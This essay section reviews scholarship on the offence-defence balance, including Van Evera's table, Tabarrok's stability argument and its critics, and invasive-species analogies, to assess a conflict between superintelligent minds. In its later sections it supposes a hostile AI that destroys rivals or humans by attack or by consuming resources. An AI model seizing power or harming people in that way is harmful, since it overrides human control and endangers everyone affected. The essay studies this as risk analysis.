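Scholars who have tested the theory against history disagree about what sets the offence-defence balance and whether it affects how often states fight. In 1984 Jack Levy reviewed how earlier writers had classified several centuries of European warfare, and found that they used different definitions and often disagreed about which side had the advantage in a given period. He concluded that the idea of a balance was too vague to be useful in theoretical analysis.

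Van Evera is much more confident. He argues that war is more likely when conquest is easy, and he gives ten reasons. One is that small changes in strength then matter more. Suppose a state that outnumbers its rival by two to one expects to be outnumbered by two to one in a few years. If an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage to conquer, neither side can conquer the other, now or later. If an attacker needs only 1.5 to one, the state can conquer its rival now, and its rival will be able to conquer it later, so it has a strong reason to attack now.

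The table gives his scores for Europe. "Overall" adds diplomacy to the military balance, mainly whether other powers would help the victim.

| Period | Military balance favoured | Overall balance favoured | Leaders believed it favoured | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defence | Neither | Neither | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attack | Attack | Attack | High |
| 1816–56 | Defence | Defence | Defence | Low |
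| 1856–71 | Neither | Attack | Attack | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defence | Defence | Defence | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defence | Defence | Attack | High |
| 1919–45 | Attack | Attack | Attack | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defence | Defence | Defence | Low |

He concludes that war follows what leaders believe about the balance more closely than it follows the real balance. But belief and the overall balance differ in only one row, 1890–1918, so this conclusion depends heavily on that period. He also estimated the scores himself, knowing when the wars had happened. Levy's review suggests that other historians would have scored some periods differently.

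The military column matches the amount of war less closely. Of the five periods in which it gives defence the advantage, three had little war, one had a medium amount and one had a great deal. Diplomacy explains some of the difference. Between 1864 and 1871, Prussia could fight Denmark, Austria and France one after another because Britain and Russia stayed out. Two minds in a contest with no third party would have no potential allies, so the military column is more relevant to them.

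Easy conquest might also make states more careful. James Fearon, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, found only mixed support for the theory and argued that states should fear war more when the loser could lose everything. Van Evera accepts the logic but says hardly any leaders have reasoned this way. Two superintelligent minds might well do so, since they would presumably see the argument at once.

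In *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000), Keir Lieber studies railways, post-1850 improvements in guns and artillery, tanks, and nuclear weapons. He concludes that technology can occasionally favour attack or defence but, contrary to Van Evera, that beliefs about the technological balance have little effect on the likelihood of war.

Lieber later expanded the argument into a book. According to *War and the Engineers*, Damon Coletta's review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Lieber found that railways and tanks could carry defenders as well as attackers, and that armies found ways round heavy firepower. Coletta objects that Lieber treats equipment separately from the methods for using it, while Van Evera counts both. Lieber and Van Evera are therefore partly arguing about different things. Lieber also assumes that strong armies quickly learn the best way to use a new weapon,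 but Germany spent years between the world wars working out how to use tanks.

Stephen Biddle argues in *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory* (2001) that commanders' choices of strategy and tactics largely determine the balance between offence and defence, and reports that these choices explain the evidence better than technology does. His 2004 book *Military Power* describes a "modern system" of fighting, in which troops spread out, hide, cover one another's movements and keep reserves well behind the front.

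Two of Biddle's cases count against the usual view that tanks made breakthroughs possible. The German infantry of March 1918 broke through with almost no tanks. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen in Normandy with roughly 1,000 tanks and the support of some 2,000 bombers, but the German defences were so deep that the attack gained only about 10 kilometres. Biddle argues that quick breakthroughs mostly happen when the defender has failed to prepare well. Two equally skilled minds would presumably both prepare well, which is mild evidence that defence would have the advantage. This evidence is weaker in orbit, because the modern system relies on cover and a satellite has none.

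The argument has continued. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, still begins by asking whether there is a meaningful balance at all.

### Tabarrok's case for a stable balance

In 2023 the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued that the balance between offence and defence rarely changes much, even when technology changes. His main evidence is a graph of the share of people who died in war each year from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies between roughly 1 and 100 deaths per 100,000 people but has almost no long-term trend. People died in war at about the same rate around 1640, when armies had horses and swords, as around 1940, when they had tanks and aircraft.

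He finds the same stability in computer security. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet hackers have not taken over the internet, nor have defenders stopped them. He reports that American military spending on computer security grew by about 4 per cent a year from 1980 to 2020, which he considers roughly in line with the growth of the online economy. In biology, the cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks.

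Tabarrok tentatively suggests that this is because every attacker must also defend. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker has to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attack easier therefore also makes its user easier to attack. He accepts that AI will bring enormous changes, but he thinks anyone who expects it to overturn the balance needs strong evidence.

To illustrate his explanation, suppose a new weapon halves the cost of seizing a province, from 100 to 50. The first state can take the province for 50, but its neighbour can take it back for 50, so the conquest is worth less than it seems. This depends on the neighbour surviving the first attack. If the weapon lets the first state destroy its neighbour completely, nobody is left to strike back, and the conqueror hardly needs to defend the province.

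Tabarrok's explanation fails when there are only two minds, the case that matters most, because there is no third party to punish the conqueror, as there could be among many states. A hostile AI with no people to feed or protect might also need much less defence than a human state.

### Whether death rates measure the balance

Critics replied that war deaths don't measure how hard it is to attack. The First World War produced one of the highest peaks on the graph at a time when defence was unusually strong. Both sides kept attacking positions they could not take, so strong defences raised the number of deaths.

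A larger advantage for attack could either raise or lower the number of deaths in war. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which wars are smaller when attack has a very large advantage than when it has a moderate one. Few people may therefore die either because attacks are hopeless or because victims give in at once. A steady death rate could hide a large change between these two situations.

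The number of deaths in a war may depend mostly on how much people will bear before they surrender or make peace. That could keep the death rate within the same range whatever weapons they use.

The range of death rates is less reassuring than the lack of a trend. In a world of 8 billion people, 1 death per 100,000 is 80,000 deaths a year, and 100 per 100,000 is 8 million. If a swing were large enough to kill everyone, the rate could not return to its average afterwards.

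The computer evidence has a different weakness, because people decide what to put online partly by how well they can protect it. In the 1940s British codebreakers read many of Germany's secret messages. Today anyone can download a cipher that, as far as the public knows, no government can break. Online banking and shopping depend on this large shift in favour of defence. Without it, there would be much less worth stealing online, and losses might be just as small. Spending on security is a better measure than losses, as Tabarrok's own figure suggests, but it would have to include what companies and households spend.

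The biological record is too short to prove much. Sequencing had been cheap for only about eight years when Tabarrok wrote, and an earlier fall in price from, say, 1,000 times what a terrorist could afford to 100 times would have made no difference. If a serious attack had a 10 per cent chance each year, there would still be a 43 per cent chance of eight years without one (0.9⁸). Cheaper sequencing also only helps with reading DNA, and an attacker needs to make DNA and grow germs too.

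These objections weaken Tabarrok's evidence for stability, but they don't show that the balance has changed sharply. Castles, siege guns and machine guns are better evidence of sharp change, and his graph gives no reason to dismiss them. His argument is stronger as a claim about the consequences of such changes. Technology may shift the advantage without making wars permanently more frequent or more deadly, because states change their behaviour in response.

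### What survivors can record

Civilisation's survival so far is, on its own, weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because only survivors can look back on it. Suppose new weapons had given civilisation a 50 per cent chance of ending in each century since 1400. Only one world in 64 would have survived the six centuries (0.5⁶), but historians in every surviving world could truthfully write that no weapon had ever ended civilisation. Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this selection effect.

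Smaller disasters are more informative, because other people survive to describe them. If attack had often gained an overwhelming advantage, we would expect whole countries to have disappeared, and many did. China had about 200 independent states in the eighth century BCE, seven in the late fifth century and one in 221 BCE. Van Evera attributes this mainly to the growing strength of attack. Large conscript armies replaced small forces of chariots, and attackers used better siege engines against city walls.

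The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Marriages, treaties and voluntary unions removed some of them, so conquest explains only part of the decline. Still, both regions show that most of the original states can disappear even while the surviving great powers balance one another.

### Extinctions and invasive species

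Other critics of Tabarrok think that the history of war is the wrong comparison, and that the arrival of superintelligent AI would be more like a new species or germ reaching a place that is not prepared for it. More than 99 per cent of species that have ever lived are extinct. About 2.4 billion years ago, microbes began to fill the air with oxygen, which probably poisoned many of the organisms around them. An AI might likewise destroy others without attacking them, by using the resources they need.

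The extinctions behind the 99 per cent figure are spread over billions of years, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. If a typical species lasts a million years, its chance of dying out in a given century is about one in 10,000. Invasive species are a more useful example. The brown tree snake reached the Pacific island of Guam around the end of the Second World War and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds within a few decades. The birds had evolved without such a predator and could not adapt in time.

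Biology can also restore a balance, though, when some victims survive the first attack. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99 per cent of those it infected. Milder strains soon became common, because the rabbits that caught them lived longer and infected more others. Resistant rabbits also survived to breed, and within seven years the death rate in wild rabbits from one standard strain fell from about 90 per cent to about 25 per cent.

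The biological comparison is probably better than the military one for a contest between a superintelligent mind and humans, because the invader may do things its victims have no defence against. It is worse for two minds of equal ability, because an equal opponent could study its attacker, copy the attacker's methods and redesign itself, which the birds of Guam could not do when the snake arrived.

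### What carries over to two superintelligent minds

Most of the historical research measures something different from what would matter in a duel between minds. Van Evera, for example, defines attack as taking and holding territory, but a mind might want only to destroy its rival. He also says that conquering is almost never easier than defending. By a period that favoured attack, he means one in which conquest was easier than usual, so attackers may have had to spend more than defenders even then (a cost ratio above 1).

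The old pattern also holds only when the opponents are similar. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an invading British and Egyptian force used machine guns, rifles and artillery to kill more than 10,000 opponents and lost about 50 men. Sixteen years later, in the First World War, both sides had machine guns, and the guns stopped invasions. A conflict between equal minds is more like the First World War than Omdurman.

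Even between equals, defence may catch up with offence too late to save the defender. Defenders took about three years to find a good answer to massed tanks, but France fell in six weeks. The Soviet Union survived long enough to use the answer because it had more land, more people and powerful allies. Faster invention would help defenders find an answer sooner, but AI might also speed up attacks. As in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the outcome depends on whether the defender finds an answer before the attack succeeds.

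In the past, new inventions were the main thing that restored the balance between offence and defence. Engineers answered the siege gun with the angled fortress, and armies answered the tank with mines and anti-tank guns. Two minds at technological maturity, having already found nearly every possible technology, couldn't expect a new invention to help the losing side. They could still change their tactics, move or build more, but an advantage that comes from physics itself would last. Past reversals are therefore much better evidence about the period before maturity than about what happens afterwards.

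Buterin is hopeful for a different reason. He thinks strength in one kind of defence can make up for weakness in another. Castles lost their value against cannon, but states found other ways to defend themselves. This works when the second defence protects against the same attack. An army in the field can stop invaders whose guns could break a wall, but good computer security doesn't protect people from germs.

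No physical defence has proved absolute, and a long record of success can mislead people about whether a defence will continue to hold. The land walls of Constantinople, built in the early fifth century, held against every besieging army for about a thousand years. But Crusaders captured the city in 1204 by attacking the weaker walls along the harbour, and Ottoman guns broke the land walls in 1453.

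The only exception is a code called the one-time pad, which Shannon proved nobody can break if it is used correctly. The historical record alone couldn't have established this, since the walls of Constantinople also held for a long time before they fell. But the pad can fail when people misuse it. In the early 1940s, the Soviet Union printed some pages of its pads twice, and American codebreakers used the repeats to read parts of nearly 3,000 messages.

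History gives good reason to doubt confident forecasts about offence and defence. The generals of 1914 thought attack would win quickly. In the 1930s many people thought bombers would destroy cities within weeks, while leaders outside Germany underestimated what tanks could do. Van Evera argues that this last mistake weakened the coalition against Hitler, because countries that thought defence was strong found German expansion less frightening. Experts made serious mistakes in both directions about weapons that already existed and that they could test, whereas nobody has yet seen the weapons that two superintelligent minds would use.
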